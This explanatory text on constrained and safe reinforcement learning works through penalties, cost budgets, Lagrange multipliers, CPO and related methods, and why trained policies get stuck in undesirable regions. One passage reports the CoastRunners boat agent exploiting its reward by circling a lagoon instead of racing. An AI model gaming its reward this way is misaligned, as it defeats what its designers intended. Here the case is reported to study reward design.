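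The network looks only a limited number of steps ahead, so it can rate an infeasible state as safe if the violation lies beyond that horizon. Mani and colleagues give the example of a long single-track road that leads to an unsafe state. The start of the road is already dangerous because the agent cannot turn off, but the network rates it as safe because the end is too far away.

### A budget in place of a penalty

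The range of penalties that work can be narrow. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a smaller safe area. With a fixed penalty of 1, the robot violated this constraint heavily, and with a penalty of 5 it never learned to earn any reward.

A *constrained Markov decision process* replaces the penalty with a limit on cost. The agent should find the policy π that solves

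maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J is the expected return, J_C is the expected total cost of an episode and d is the *budget*. People usually find it easier to choose d than p, because d has a direct meaning, such as half a marked step per episode. The choice also doesn't require them to know how much reward the shortcut offers.

If the grid robot has a budget of an average of 0.5 marked steps per episode, it can take the short route, which uses 2, in at most 25% of episodes. The short route earns more, so the best policy uses the whole budget and has an average return of 0.25 × 16 + 0.75 × 10 = 11.5.

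Most methods find such a policy with a *Lagrange multiplier* λ, a penalty weight that changes during training. They combine reward and cost in a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

For a given λ, the agent maximises this as if λ were an ordinary penalty. The grid robot does best by always taking the short route if λ is below 3, and by always taking the detour if λ is above 3. At exactly 3 the two routes are equally good, and only then can a mixture be optimal. So the multiplier here is 3, the same as the threshold for the fixed penalty. It also gives the rate at which tightening the budget reduces reward, so allowing 0.1 fewer marked steps would lower the best average return by 0.3.

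The optimal policy in this example drives through the marked cells in one episode out of four. Over 1,000 episodes, it takes 500 steps in marked cells and still satisfies the constraint. An average budget permits regular violations, and a reward-maximising agent will use it up when shortcuts increase reward. This may be acceptable for wear on a gearbox, but a budget of 0.01 crashes per trip would allow a policy that crashes on one trip in a hundred. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2025) acknowledges that limits that hold on every run are harder to express in this framework.

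Setting the budget to zero forbids all violations in principle, but in practice it prevents the multiplier λ from ever falling. Training raises λ when the cost is above the budget and lowers it when the cost is below, and the cost cannot be below zero. Every violation by an exploring agent therefore pushes λ further towards the excessive penalties that made Mani and colleagues' agent give up.

### Why multipliers lag and oscillate

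The usual training procedure alternates between two updates. It improves the policy with a combined advantage, A(s, a) − λ · A_C(s, a), where A_C is the advantage calculated from costs instead of rewards. Then it adjusts the multiplier:

λ ← max(0, λ + α · (J_C(π) − d))

Here α is a learning rate. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned penalty weight for violating the constraint and says the method requires only small changes to existing code.

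The grid robot shows the problem when λ starts at 0, α is 0.8, and the robot finds the best route for the current λ before each adjustment. The short route takes 1.5 more marked steps than the budget allows, so λ rises by 1.2 each time, to 1.2, 2.4 and then 3.6. Until λ exceeds 3, every run goes through the marked cells. The robot then switches to the detour, which is 0.5 under the budget, so λ falls by 0.4 each time, to 3.2 and then 2.8. At 2.8 the short route is best again, and the multiplier starts to cycle through 4.0, 3.6, 3.2 and 2.8. Each cycle contains three policies that always take the detour and one that always takes the short route. The average over the cycle is exactly 0.5 marked steps, but no single policy is the 25% mixture, and every fourth policy takes four times as many marked steps as the budget allows.

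In real training, the policy also changes gradually, which adds a second delay. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explain the oscillation using control engineering. The ordinary multiplier is the running sum of past violations, which engineers call *integral control*. This sum grows while the cost is above the budget, even if the cost is already falling, so the multiplier peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does.

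For a simplified version with a constraint g(x) = 0, the two updates together give the equation

ẍ + A·ẋ + α·g(x)·∇g(x) = 0

In this equation, the vector x holds the parameters being trained, and g measures how far the constraint is from being met. The last term acts like a spring that pulls the parameters back to the limit, and the matrix A acts like friction. Too little friction makes the parameters swing past the limit and back. Raising α makes the multiplier respond faster but also stiffens the spring.

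Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a *PID controller*, a standard device in engineering that reacts to the present error and its rate of change as well as to the sum of past errors. If e is the excess of cost over budget, then

λ = K_P · e + K_I · (sum of past e) + K_D · (rate of change of e)

with λ never allowed below zero. The K_P term adds friction to the equation, so it damps the oscillation. The K_D term raises the penalty while the cost is still climbing, though Stooke and colleagues warn that it can cause instability. In their example of a four-legged robot pressing buttons, the cost and the ordinary multiplier oscillated throughout training, and the controller reduced both the swings and the violations.

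This leaves three weights to tune. According to *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a newer collection of test tasks, the multiplier oscillates again if K_P is too large and adjusts slowly if it is too small. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the sum of past errors grows very quickly if the budget is tight and the first policies are unsafe. It proposes replacing the sum with a weighted average that gradually discounts old errors.

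Starting with a high multiplier does not solve the problem either. When Achiam and colleagues tried a starting value of 1,000 on a simple simulated robot, it kept the cost within the limit but could reduce the return substantially. The protection also may not last. Their four-legged robot roughly satisfied its constraint for about 350 training iterations because it could not yet run. Once it learned to run, the cost rose too quickly for the multiplier to keep up.

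### Constraining each update

Constrained Policy Optimization, or CPO, is Achiam and colleagues' answer to this lag. Instead of waiting for a violation and then raising the price, it predicts the cost of the next policy and rules out updates that would exceed the budget. From the current policy π_k, the next policy is the solution to

maximise E[ A(s, a) ]

subject to J_C(π_k) + E[ A_C(s, a) ] / (1 − γ) ≤ d

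and D_KL(π, π_k) ≤ δ

The first line favours actions that did better than average. In the second, J_C(π_k) is the current policy's cost, and the other term estimates how much the new policy would add to it, with γ as the discount factor. The third limits the average difference between the action probabilities of the current and new policies, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This limit defines a *trust region*, the set of policies close enough to the current one for its data to give a reasonable estimate.

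Suppose the grid robot takes the short route in 10% of episodes, for an average cost of 0.2 per episode. The reward favours taking it every time. Under CPO, the next update can raise the share to at most 25%, where the predicted cost reaches the limit of 0.5, and the trust region may allow only a smaller increase. CPO also uses a multiplier internally, but it recalculates the multiplier from scratch for each update, so past errors do not accumulate.

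The prediction is only approximate because it uses the states that the old policy visited. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where ε is the largest expected cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With typical values of δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the error term is about 1,400 × ε. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative as soon as ε is above roughly 0.07. The theorem shows that smaller steps give better control of the cost, but it guarantees little at the step sizes people use.

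In practice, CPO also replaces the objective and the constraint with linear approximations and estimates everything from samples. If the policy exceeds the cost limit and no allowed update would bring it back within the limit, CPO takes a step that only reduces cost. In simulations with a point robot, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit and kept it close. A multiplier method with the same trust region usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training.

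### Keeping the trust region inside the safe set

CPO's constraint has no effect until an update would reach the cost limit. Milosevic and colleagues report that CPO then tends to oscillate around the limit and overshoot it, because its cost estimates are noisy. Their method, C-TRPO, changes how the trust region measures distance, so that policies count as further away the more of the remaining cost budget they use.

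The new distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence plus β times a barrier term, where β sets the strength of the barrier. For one of the barriers they propose, the term is

m / m′ − 1 − log(m / m′)

where m is the unused budget of the current policy and m′ that of the new one. If the grid robot uses 0.1 of its budget of 0.5, then m = 0.4. Moving to a policy that uses 0.2 gives a barrier term of 0.05, and moving to one that uses 0.3 gives 0.31. For a policy that uses 0.49 the term is 35, and at 0.5 it is infinite. A trust region of any finite size therefore contains only policies within the budget.

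If the algorithm could calculate this distance exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never violate the constraint during training. The constraint applies to expected cost, so single episodes could still exceed the budget. In practice, the algorithm must estimate the cost of both policies, and estimation errors can push it over the limit. It then reduces the cost to 80% of the budget before it optimizes for reward again, and this margin reduces repeated crossings. As β approaches zero, the method becomes CPO. Values of β above 1 began to reduce the return, so Milosevic and colleagues recommend 1.

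### When reward and cost pull in different directions

CPO and C-TRPO learn on-policy, so the policy they constrain also collects the data. Off-policy methods often collect data with a separate exploration policy that takes more risks than the policy being trained, so data collection can be unsafe even when the trained policy is safe.

The COX-Q algorithm, from *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026), controls this exploration directly by shifting the trained policy's action. While the predicted cost is within the budget, the shift follows the reward gradient g_r, the change of action that raises the predicted return fastest. Above the budget, the ordinary combination would be g_r − λ·g_c, where g_c is the change that raises the predicted cost fastest. If the reward gradient is large, this combination can still raise the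 predicted cost further.

Suppose a robot can adjust its steering and speed, with g_r = (4, 1) and g_c = (1, 0). Steering right then raises both reward and cost, while driving faster raises only reward. With λ = 1, the combined direction is (3, 1), which still steers right and raises the cost. COX-Q removes the part that raises the cost and keeps (0, 1), so the robot drives faster without steering towards the hazard. In general, COX-Q picks the direction closest to the original that neither raises the predicted cost nor lowers the predicted return. It then shortens the step if the full step would bring the predicted cost above the budget.

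The benefit of COX-Q's exploration rule depends on how often reward and cost conflict. In tasks where simulated robots earned reward for speed but had a speed limit, COX-Q kept the cost of data collection near or below the budget, while competing off-policy methods exceeded it in at least one task. In navigation among scattered obstacles, conflicts occurred in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps, and the rule made little difference. The main problem there was that the agent underestimated future cost early in training because violations were rare in its data. COX-Q relies on these estimates, so it cannot reliably control cost when they are too low.

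Li and colleagues also trained five algorithms on three simulated driving scenarios (overtaking, an intersection and a T-junction) with a budget close to zero. The table shows the results summed across the three scenarios.

| Algorithm | Collisions in 6,000 test runs | Test runs that timed out | Collisions and road departures in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, PID multiplier | 709 | 0 | 14,179 |
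| Off-policy, multiplier | 282 | 2 | 5,290 |
| CAL (cautious cost estimates) | 245 | 19 | 3,958 |
| ORAC (optimistic exploration) | 143 | 985 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 132 | 5 | 4,582 |

COX-Q had the fewest test collisions overall, and unlike ORAC, it did not avoid them by hesitating until time ran out. CAL had fewer accidents during training, so the ranking depends on whether safety in training or in the finished policy matters more. Each algorithm was trained only once per scenario, so small differences are unreliable. None of them came close to the intended safety level in the overtaking scenario. COX-Q's car crashed or left the road in 103 of 2,000 tests, at a cost of 10 each, for an average cost of about 0.5 per run before discounting, compared with a budget of 0.01. Li and colleagues attribute the poor results there partly to a simulator in which other cars change lanes instantly and without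 signalling.

### What the benchmarks show

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push objects among hazards. Their comparison of algorithms was important because it challenged the idea that CPO's more complicated update was worthwhile. According to Stooke and colleagues, simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better in that comparison. Nangue Tasse and colleagues instead report that CPO accumulated less cost than a multiplier version of the same base algorithm. The first account is probably more reliable, since Achiam co-wrote the 2019 comparison, the CPO paper and the paper by Stooke and colleagues.

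A newer comparison by Milosevic and colleagues covers ten algorithms on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, with 10 million training steps and five runs per task. It measures the cost of the final policy, but also the *cost regret*, which adds up every excess over the budget during training:

regret = Σ max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

A policy below the budget adds nothing to the sum, so later caution cannot offset earlier violations. The grid robot's cycling multiplier would look perfect if judged by average cost, but its regret would grow by 1.5 every cycle.

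CPO's final policies exceeded the budget. The multiplier version of TRPO, the trust-region algorithm on which CPO is based, ended within it but had notably higher regret than the other methods that did so, which means it swung around the limit more during training. C-TRPO ended within the budget with a return close to the best and lower regret than the other high-return methods. P3O, a penalty method, had even lower regret but also a lower return, because it stayed far below the limit. Milosevic and colleagues designed C-TRPO themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

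Mani and colleagues' results show a similar trade-off between return and cost. On a navigation task from Safety Gym, CPO earned a return of 6.25 at a cost rate of 1.61 on their scale, while a PID multiplier earned 2.96 at a cost rate of 1.09. All these benchmarks set budgets well above zero, such as 10 violations per episode for navigation in Li and colleagues' tests, so an algorithm can score well without avoiding hazards altogether.

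### Forgetting a danger

An agent that has learned to avoid a region can go back to it later. If a multiplier sets the penalty, the agent may return because the multiplier has fallen, as in the grid robot's cycle. But an agent can also return when the penalty never changes. Once it stays away from a danger, its new data contain no examples of that danger. The network keeps adjusting its parameters to fit the states the agent does visit, and these changes can raise its estimates for the states the agent avoids. Eventually the estimates for the dangerous states rise enough that the agent enters them, receives the penalty and learns to avoid them again. Saunders and colleagues also attributed their Pong agent's continued attempts at catastrophes after long training to this kind of forgetting.

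In 2016 Lipton and colleagues called this the "Sisyphean curse" of reinforcement learning and proposed a remedy called *intrinsic fear*. As Nangue Tasse and colleagues summarise it, a separate network learns to predict the probability F(s) that the agent will reach an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. The algorithm then subtracts a multiple of this probability from the value the agent is learning to predict:

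target = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − λ · F(s′)

Here s′ is the next state, and λ is a fixed "fear factor" instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The penalty now applies in the states leading up to the danger, so the agent can receive it without another disaster. The fear network can also keep training on old examples after the agent has stopped producing new ones. But the fear factor is another penalty that someone has to choose, and setting it too high changes which policy is best.

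Forgetting is easiest to measure when an agent moves to a new task. In *SAFEADAPT*, Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) trained agents to cross a frozen lake with holes in the ice, continued training on a lake with the holes in different places, then tested the agents on the first lake again. With ordinary training, the share of test runs without an unsafe action fell from 100% to 10%, and none of the agents reached the goal any more. Penalising changes to important parameters, a common method against forgetting, kept 60% of runs safe. All the agents had mastered the second lake, so their performance there did not show what they had forgotten.

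Their own method, SafeAdapt, limits the policy's parameters directly. People first provide a rule that identifies every action that could lead straight into a hole. A program then looks for a range around each of the original policy's parameters, such that every combination of values within these ranges is safe on the first lake. It proves this by calculating bounds on the network's output for all the combinations at once. After every training update, SafeAdapt moves any parameter outside its range back to the nearest edge.

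The proof uses the fact that the most probable action is safe if the safe actions have a high enough combined probability. Suppose three of the four possible actions in a state are safe. If their combined probability is above 75%, at least one of them has a probability above 25%, while the unsafe action has a probability below 25%, so the most probable action is safe. With M safe actions, the threshold is M / (1 + M).

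SafeAdapt kept the agents 100% safe on the first lake, and they still mastered the second. On the largest lake tested (8 × 8 cells), the restriction modestly reduced performance on the new task. The guarantee covers only the dangers of the old task, so an agent can still fall into new holes while it learns where they are. The guarantee also requires a finite list of states and an agent that always takes its most probable action. Even with every parameter inside its certified range, an agent that explores by choosing actions at random can pick an unsafe one with a probability of up to 25% in the three-action example.

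## Why can a policy that has entered an undesirable region fail to leave it?

Before each adjustment of the penalty, the grid robot with the cycling multiplier found the best route for the current value, so it switched to the detour as soon as the penalty passed 3. A real policy has to discover the detour from its own rollouts, which may hardly ever include it. The policy can then keep driving through marked cells for thousands of updates, even though it is penalised every time.

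This problem differs from a trap, where no change to the training can help an agent that is already inside. The grid robot can turn round in any cell, so if it keeps crossing the marked ones, the problem is what it has learned. Yang and colleagues likewise distinguish infeasible states from states where one policy fails but another would succeed. Engineers can often tell which problem they have by letting a person or a scripted controller take over from the same state. If either can drive the robot out, a better policy could too.

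Suppose the robot has trained on reward alone and takes the short route in 99% of rollouts. People then mark the two cells and subtract p = 6 points for each marked step. The short route now returns 16 − 12 = 4, while the detour still returns 10. The penalty is twice as large as it needs to be, and the robot would gain 6 points by switching.

### A batch with nothing to compare

A simple way to estimate advantages is to collect a batch of rollouts and subtract the batch's average return from each rollout's return. If all 20 rollouts in a batch take the short route, each returns 4 and the average is 4, so every advantage is 0 and the policy doesn't change. With a penalty of 600, each return and the average are −1,184, so every advantage is still 0.

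If a robot takes the detour 1% of the time, about 82% of its 20-rollout batches (0.99^20) contain no detour. It learns only from the other 18%. About one batch in six contains exactly one detour. The average is then 4.3, which gives the detour an advantage of +5.7 and each of the other rollouts −0.3. For a 95% chance of at least one detour, the robot would need a batch of 299 rollouts, or about 3,000 if it took the detour only once in 1,000 rollouts.

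A constraint has the same problem. If every rollout has two marked steps, the cost advantage is also 0, so the Lagrange multiplier has no effect on the policy update. The multiplier still rises because the cost is above the budget. With the budget and learning rate of the earlier example, it rises by 1.2 per update. If a robot takes the detour once in 1,000 rollouts, it goes through about 50 batches before a detour appears, and by then the multiplier has reached about 60. The detour's combined advantage in that batch is 108, compared with 5.7 under the fixed penalty, so a long period without learning can end in one very large update.

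Language model training often compares each answer with the average of a small group of answers to the same question, and researchers have measured how often these groups lack contrast. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers to school maths problems and found that 69% gave no gradient, mostly because all four answers were wrong. Accuracy rose only from 25.5% to 28.4% with groups of four but reached 81.7% with groups of eight, which is good evidence that the small groups had been the obstacle. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the usual loss and accuracy curves look stable when groups stop giving a gradient, so engineers can easily miss the problem.

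### A gradient that shrinks with the probability

With an enormous batch, some rollouts would take the detour every time, and the robot would still learn slowly. The reason lies in how a policy usually turns its parameters into probabilities. It computes a score θ(a) for each action and applies the *softmax* function:

π(a) = exp θ(a) / Σ_b exp θ(b)

Treat the choice of route as a single decision, so that the expected return is J = Σ_b π(b) · R(b), where R(b) is the return of route b. A small increase in θ(a) raises π(a) at the rate π(a) · (1 − π(a)) and lowers each other probability π(b) at the rate π(a) · π(b). Multiplying each change by the corresponding return and adding them up gives

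∂J/∂θ(a) = π(a) · (R(a) − J) = π(a) · A(a)

The gradient for an action's score is the action's probability times its advantage. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) starts its analysis from this formula. In a problem with several states, the gradient is also proportional to how often the policy visits the state.

The table applies the formula to the robot. The last column assumes exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01.

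| Share of detours | Expected return | Advantage of the detour | Gradient for the detour's score | Updates until the share is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 4.6 | 5.4 | 0.54 | about 110 |
| 1% | 4.06 | 5.94 | 0.059 | about 900 |
| 0.1% | 4.006 | 5.994 | 0.006 | about 8,400 |

The advantage is largest when the detour is rare, but it can't exceed 6, while the detour's probability can fall arbitrarily close to zero. At a probability of 1%, the gradient is 25 times weaker than at 50%. Each further tenfold drop in the starting probability makes recovery take almost ten times as long.

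A larger penalty does help here, because the exact gradient is proportional to the difference between the two returns. Raising p from 6 to 60 widens that difference from 6 points to 114 and makes the gradient 19 times larger. However, some algorithms divide the advantages by their standard deviation within the batch, which cancels the benefit.

Other bad options can make it even harder for the policy to leave. Suppose a third route crosses 10 marked cells in 12 steps and returns 20 − 12 − 60 = −52. If the robot takes the short route 94% of the time, the third route 5% and the detour 1%, its average return is 1.26. The short route is now better than average, with an advantage of 2.74 and a gradient of 2.58, while the detour's gradient is only 0.087. Each update therefore strengthens the short route about 30 times as much as the detour, and the detour becomes even rarer, although it is the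 best of the three. The short route's advantage stays positive until the robot takes the third route less than about a ninth as often as the detour.

Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this effect *self-trapping*. If undesirable behaviour is penalised in proportion to how bad it is, training rewards the agent for moving to moderately bad actions while it still takes some very bad ones. By the time the very bad actions have disappeared, the agent may have almost stopped trying anything good.

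Mei and colleagues demonstrated the slowdown on a problem with three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. They compared two starting policies that both chose the worst action 94% of the time. The first chose the best action 5% of the time and the second-best 1%, and came close to the optimal policy within 100 updates. The second chose the best action 1% of the time and the second-best 5%. It first moved towards the second-best action, then took more than 7,000 updates to move away from it. The gradients were exact, so a shortage of samples can't explain the delay. In a follow-up paper, Mei and several of the same colleagues called this effect the "softmax gravity well". According to *Sampling Through the Lens of Sequential Decision Making* (2022), they also observed it in a four-room maze and on the MNIST images of handwritten digits.

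In theory, a softmax policy eventually leaves the undesirable region. Mei and colleagues prove that, in a single-decision problem with exact gradients, the gap to the best policy shrinks at least as fast as 1/(c² · t), where t is the number of updates and c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. If c is 0.01, the bound is 10,000/t, which is too loose to be of much use during the first 10,000 updates.

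Learning can be far slower when the agent has to plan further ahead. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs tasks where the number of updates grows as a power of the number of states, and the exponent grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps ahead the agent has to plan. This happens even with exact gradients and a favourable starting policy. The survey *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) gives the conditions for this result, which include a discount factor γ above 0.96 and a large number of states. The result is a worst case, and an ordinary task with those properties need not be nearly as slow.

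### A way out that takes many steps

So far the robot could avoid the marked cells with one decision. Suppose instead that it starts deep inside a large marked area and has to make five right choices in a row to get out. It makes each right choice with probability 0.1, and a single wrong one keeps it inside until the rollout ends. Its chance of getting out is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000 rollouts. With 20 rollouts per batch, about one batch in 5,000 includes an escape.

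The softmax formula shows why none of the five choices improves on its own. Let B be the benefit of getting out. At the fifth choice, the right action has an advantage of 0.9 × B, but the robot gets that far in only one rollout in 10,000. The robot always reaches the first choice, but the right action there has almost no advantage, because the robot will probably get one of the next four choices wrong. The product of the visit frequency, the probability of the right action and its advantage is 0.000009 × B at all five choices. Practice at any one choice therefore helps only if the robot is already good at the others.

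A cost of 1 inside the undesirable region and 0 outside it doesn't show the learner how to leave. Because the cost is uniform inside the region, a rollout that makes four right choices and then a wrong one receives the same cost as one that makes no progress. The learner therefore can't tell from the cost that the first rollout came close to getting out.

In *AutoCost*, He, Zhao and Liu (2023) compare this with the well-known difficulty of learning from rewards that come only at the end of a task. In Safety Gym, they trained CPO and a multiplier method with costs of 0 or 1. With a limit of 0.5, both methods brought the average cost down to about 0.5, but with a limit of zero, neither reached zero violations. Lowering the limit further did not make up for the little information these costs provide. Limits of −0.1 and −1, which no policy can meet, helped the multiplier method no more than a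 limit of zero did. CPO stopped violating the constraint at −1, but its return dropped sharply.

He and colleagues then added a cost for every step that brought the robot closer to the nearest hazard. With this cost, robots trained with CPO soon stopped entering hazards, though they again earned less reward, and those trained with the multiplier method came close to zero violations with a satisfactory return. So a flat cost holds learning back. But the added cost applied to robots approaching a hazard from outside. A robot in the middle of a marked area would need a signal based on its distance from the edge, and the experiment doesn't test whether that would bring it out.

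### Reward inside the region

Weak or missing gradients leave the policy where it is. Reward inside an undesirable region can actively hold it there.

The best-known case is a boat-racing game called CoastRunners, in which the player earns points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress towards the finish. The researchers had assumed that a high score would go with finishing the race. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap so that the targets had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, but it scored 20% more on average than human players, and more than anyone could earn by completing the course normally.

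DeepMind (2020) notes that the points for targets had changed which policy was optimal. Circling maximised the agent's reward, so more exploration or a better learning algorithm would only have led it to the lagoon sooner. The same is true of the grid robot when p = 2 and the short route still returns 12. In both cases, people have to change the reward before the agent has any reason to leave.

Nobody had marked the lagoon as undesirable. If the researchers had then added a penalty large enough to make finishing the race worth more than circling, the agent would still have had to discover that finishing was better. All its rollouts would have come from the lagoon, far from the finish, and carried much the same penalty.

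The first attempts to leave may also score worse than staying. Suppose one of the robot's marked cells contains a charger that gives 7 points per step. Staying there returns 0 after the penalty of 6 and the step cost of 1. The goal is 10 steps away through unmarked cells, and driving straight to it returns 10. If the robot misses the goal, it loses 10 points over the same 10 steps. Leaving is better than staying only if the robot reaches the goal on more than half of its attempts. A policy that has spent its training at the charger has not practised reaching the goal. If it succeeds 10% of the time, leaving returns −8 on average, which gives leaving a negative advantage, so each update makes it rarer.

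The calculation resembles what happened to Mani and colleagues' agent in Island Navigation, which shuttled between a few cells near the start because everything else looked worse. OpenAI observed only that the boat was drawn to the lagoon, and its account doesn't report any attempt to use penalties to drive it out.

### When the argument fails

These calculations describe a learner that sees only rollouts of its current policy, compares them with an up-to-date average, has no other reason to vary its behaviour and always starts in the same place. If any of these conditions is false, the robot may get out much more easily.

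An off-policy learner may still have data from 50 detours early in training, from which it can learn that the detour returns 10. If it also recalculates its old returns with the new penalty, it finds that the short route returns 4. An algorithm that chooses the action with the highest estimated value will then switch to the detour, however rarely the current policy takes it. Without the recalculation, the recorded return for the short route is still 16.

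Some off-policy methods lack this advantage because they correct for the age of the data, weighting each rollout by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent recorded it. If the robot once took the detour in half of its rollouts and now takes it in 1% of them, a detour recorded at that earlier time gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, which reintroduces the small factor. Replayed data also cannot include a way out that the agent has never taken.

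Many algorithms subtract a learned value estimate instead of the batch average. Just after people mark the cells, this estimate is still about 15.94, the average return without the penalty. A rollout on the short route returns 4, so its advantage is −11.94, and every batch without a detour now pushes the robot away from the short route. This appears to solve the problem, at least until the estimate adjusts to the penalized returns.

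But on average the robot doesn't escape any faster. The detour's return of 10 is also below 15.94, so a batch that contains a detour pushes the robot away from the detour too. A batch of 20 with no detour raises the detour's score by 0.119, and a batch with one lowers it by 0.18. Averaged over many batches, the gradient is 0.059, exactly as before, so the reference only changes how the signal is spread over the batches. If the code also centres the advantages within each batch, the reference has no effect at all.

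A reference between the two returns works better because both kinds of rollout push the policy in the right direction. With a reference of 7, the short route scores −3 and the detour +3. Nie and colleagues tested the equivalent for their language model by giving every right answer +1 and every wrong one −1. With groups of four, accuracy reached 73.8%, although the expected gradient was only about 40% larger than with the group average as the reference. They conclude that getting some signal from every group is what matters. The average gradient's size alone can't easily explain the result, but the evidence comes mainly from one model and one set of problems.

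Many algorithms use an **entropy bonus** to reward the agent for keeping its choices random. They add −τ · log π(a) to the return of each action, where the weight τ is called the temperature, so rarer actions get a larger bonus. With τ = 2, the gradient for the 1% detour rises from 0.059 to 0.150. The learner can calculate the effect of the bonus from its own probabilities, even when the batch contains no detour. Mei and colleagues prove that with this bonus the remaining gap shrinks exponentially, although the speed still depends on the smallest probability in the policy. The 2023 survey describes a harsher alternative, a *log barrier*, which penalises probabilities close to zero and makes the required number of updates polynomial in the size of the problem.

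With the entropy bonus, the best policy chooses each route with probability proportional to exp(R/τ). With τ = 2, the robot would therefore keep committing violations for as long as the bonus lasts, taking the short route in 4.7% of rollouts. The bonus also doesn't help when the way out takes many steps. If there are 10 actions at each step, even a completely random policy makes each right choice with probability 0.1, so it makes the five right choices needed to escape only once in 100,000 rollouts. Mei and colleagues argue more generally that entropy encourages exploration but doesn't account for what the agent has yet to learn.

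**Varied starting states** make the way out easier to learn. If the robot starts equally often at each of the five choices on the way out, it gets out in 1 rollout in 45 instead of 1 in 100,000. Most of these successes come from the last position, where it needs only one right choice. Once it has learned that choice, the second-to-last position becomes easy as well.

The convergence proof by Mei and colleagues requires every state to have some chance of being the starting state. They also show that if a problem consists of separate decisions and the agent never starts at one of them, the gradient for that decision is exactly zero, and the policy can settle on a wrong choice there permanently. Varied starts are easy to arrange in a simulator, but somebody has to carry a real robot to each starting position.

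The formulas treat each score as a separate number, but in a neural network the same parameters affect many states. What the robot learns about marked cells elsewhere may therefore make the short route less likely, or more likely, before it has tried the detour once. Mei and Osband propose an update that provably removes self-trapping when each score is separate, then give an exact counterexample in which shared parameters keep the policy at a mixture of good and bad actions. In their tests with a neural network on MNIST, the update still recovered from bad starting policies faster than the ordinary policy gradient. Optimisers such as Adam also scale each step by the recent size of the gradient, so a small gradient doesn't always mean a small step.

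### Experiments that start from a violating policy

Few experiments in safe reinforcement learning start with a policy that breaks the constraint and measure how long it takes to recover. Most start with a policy that is cautious or can't do much yet, like the four-legged robot in the CPO experiments before it learned to run.

In *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Marzabal and Cortés (2025) ran an experiment with a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target among five obstacles. They set the policy's initial parameters at random, which usually made it unsafe, and trained it for 4,000 updates with 200 rollouts each. They then counted how many of the policies produced during training satisfied the constraint, averaged over five training runs.

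| Method | Safe policies during training | Average return at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier starting at 0 | 2.17% | −60.5 |
| Multiplier starting at 4 | 83.28% | −60.7 |
| CPO | 99.72% | −61.5 |
| RL-SGF (their own method) | 99.83% | −48.0 |

CPO and RL-SGF recovered almost immediately. Of 4,000 updates, about 11 produced unsafe policies with CPO and about 7 with RL-SGF. The multiplier method hardly ever produced a safe policy when its multiplier started at 0. Its penalty probably rose too slowly, since the same method did far better when the multiplier started at 4.

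A robot that begins in violation can get out, but these robots had several advantages over one whose behaviour has settled. The random noise in their actions stayed the same size throughout training, so their rollouts never became identical. Mestres and colleagues subtracted no average from the returns, so equal returns within a batch would not be reduced to zero. A random policy also has no strong preference for particular actions that training must undo. The grid robot that takes the short route 99% of the time is a harder case, as is a boat that has learned to circle reliably.

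Theory gives only limited guarantees for a policy that starts over the limit. In *Convergent Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2019) present a constrained algorithm that can begin with such a policy. When its local approximation of the problem has no solution within the limit, the algorithm loosens the limit by the smallest amount that allows one. The authors prove that the algorithm converges to a *stationary point*, where, to first order, no small change to the parameters gives an improvement. That point may not be the best policy, and the proof doesn't bound how long it takes to reach it.

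A direct test would train a policy under one reward until it settles in a region, then mark that region as undesirable and record how often the training batches contain a way out and how large the gradients are. Mei and colleagues came closest to testing the shrinking gradient, but they used three actions and no constraint. The five-step exit and charger examples are based only on arithmetic.

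## How can a policy that is already in an undesirable region be brought out?

A policy can stay in an undesirable region because its rollouts are all alike, the gradient towards the exit is tiny, leaving takes many correct steps, or the region yields reward. A remedy for one of these obstacles may not help with another.

### Lowering the cost before anything else

CPO normally picks the best update that keeps the predicted cost within the budget. A policy can be so far over the budget that the trust region contains no such update. Achiam and colleagues then use a recovery step that ignores reward:

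θ_new = θ − √( 2δ / (bᵀ H⁻¹ b) ) · H⁻¹ b

Here b is the gradient of the expected cost, H measures how much the action probabilities change when the parameters change, and δ is the size of the trust region. H⁻¹b is the direction that changes the cost most for a given change in the probabilities. The square root scales the step to end at the edge of the trust region, however small b is.

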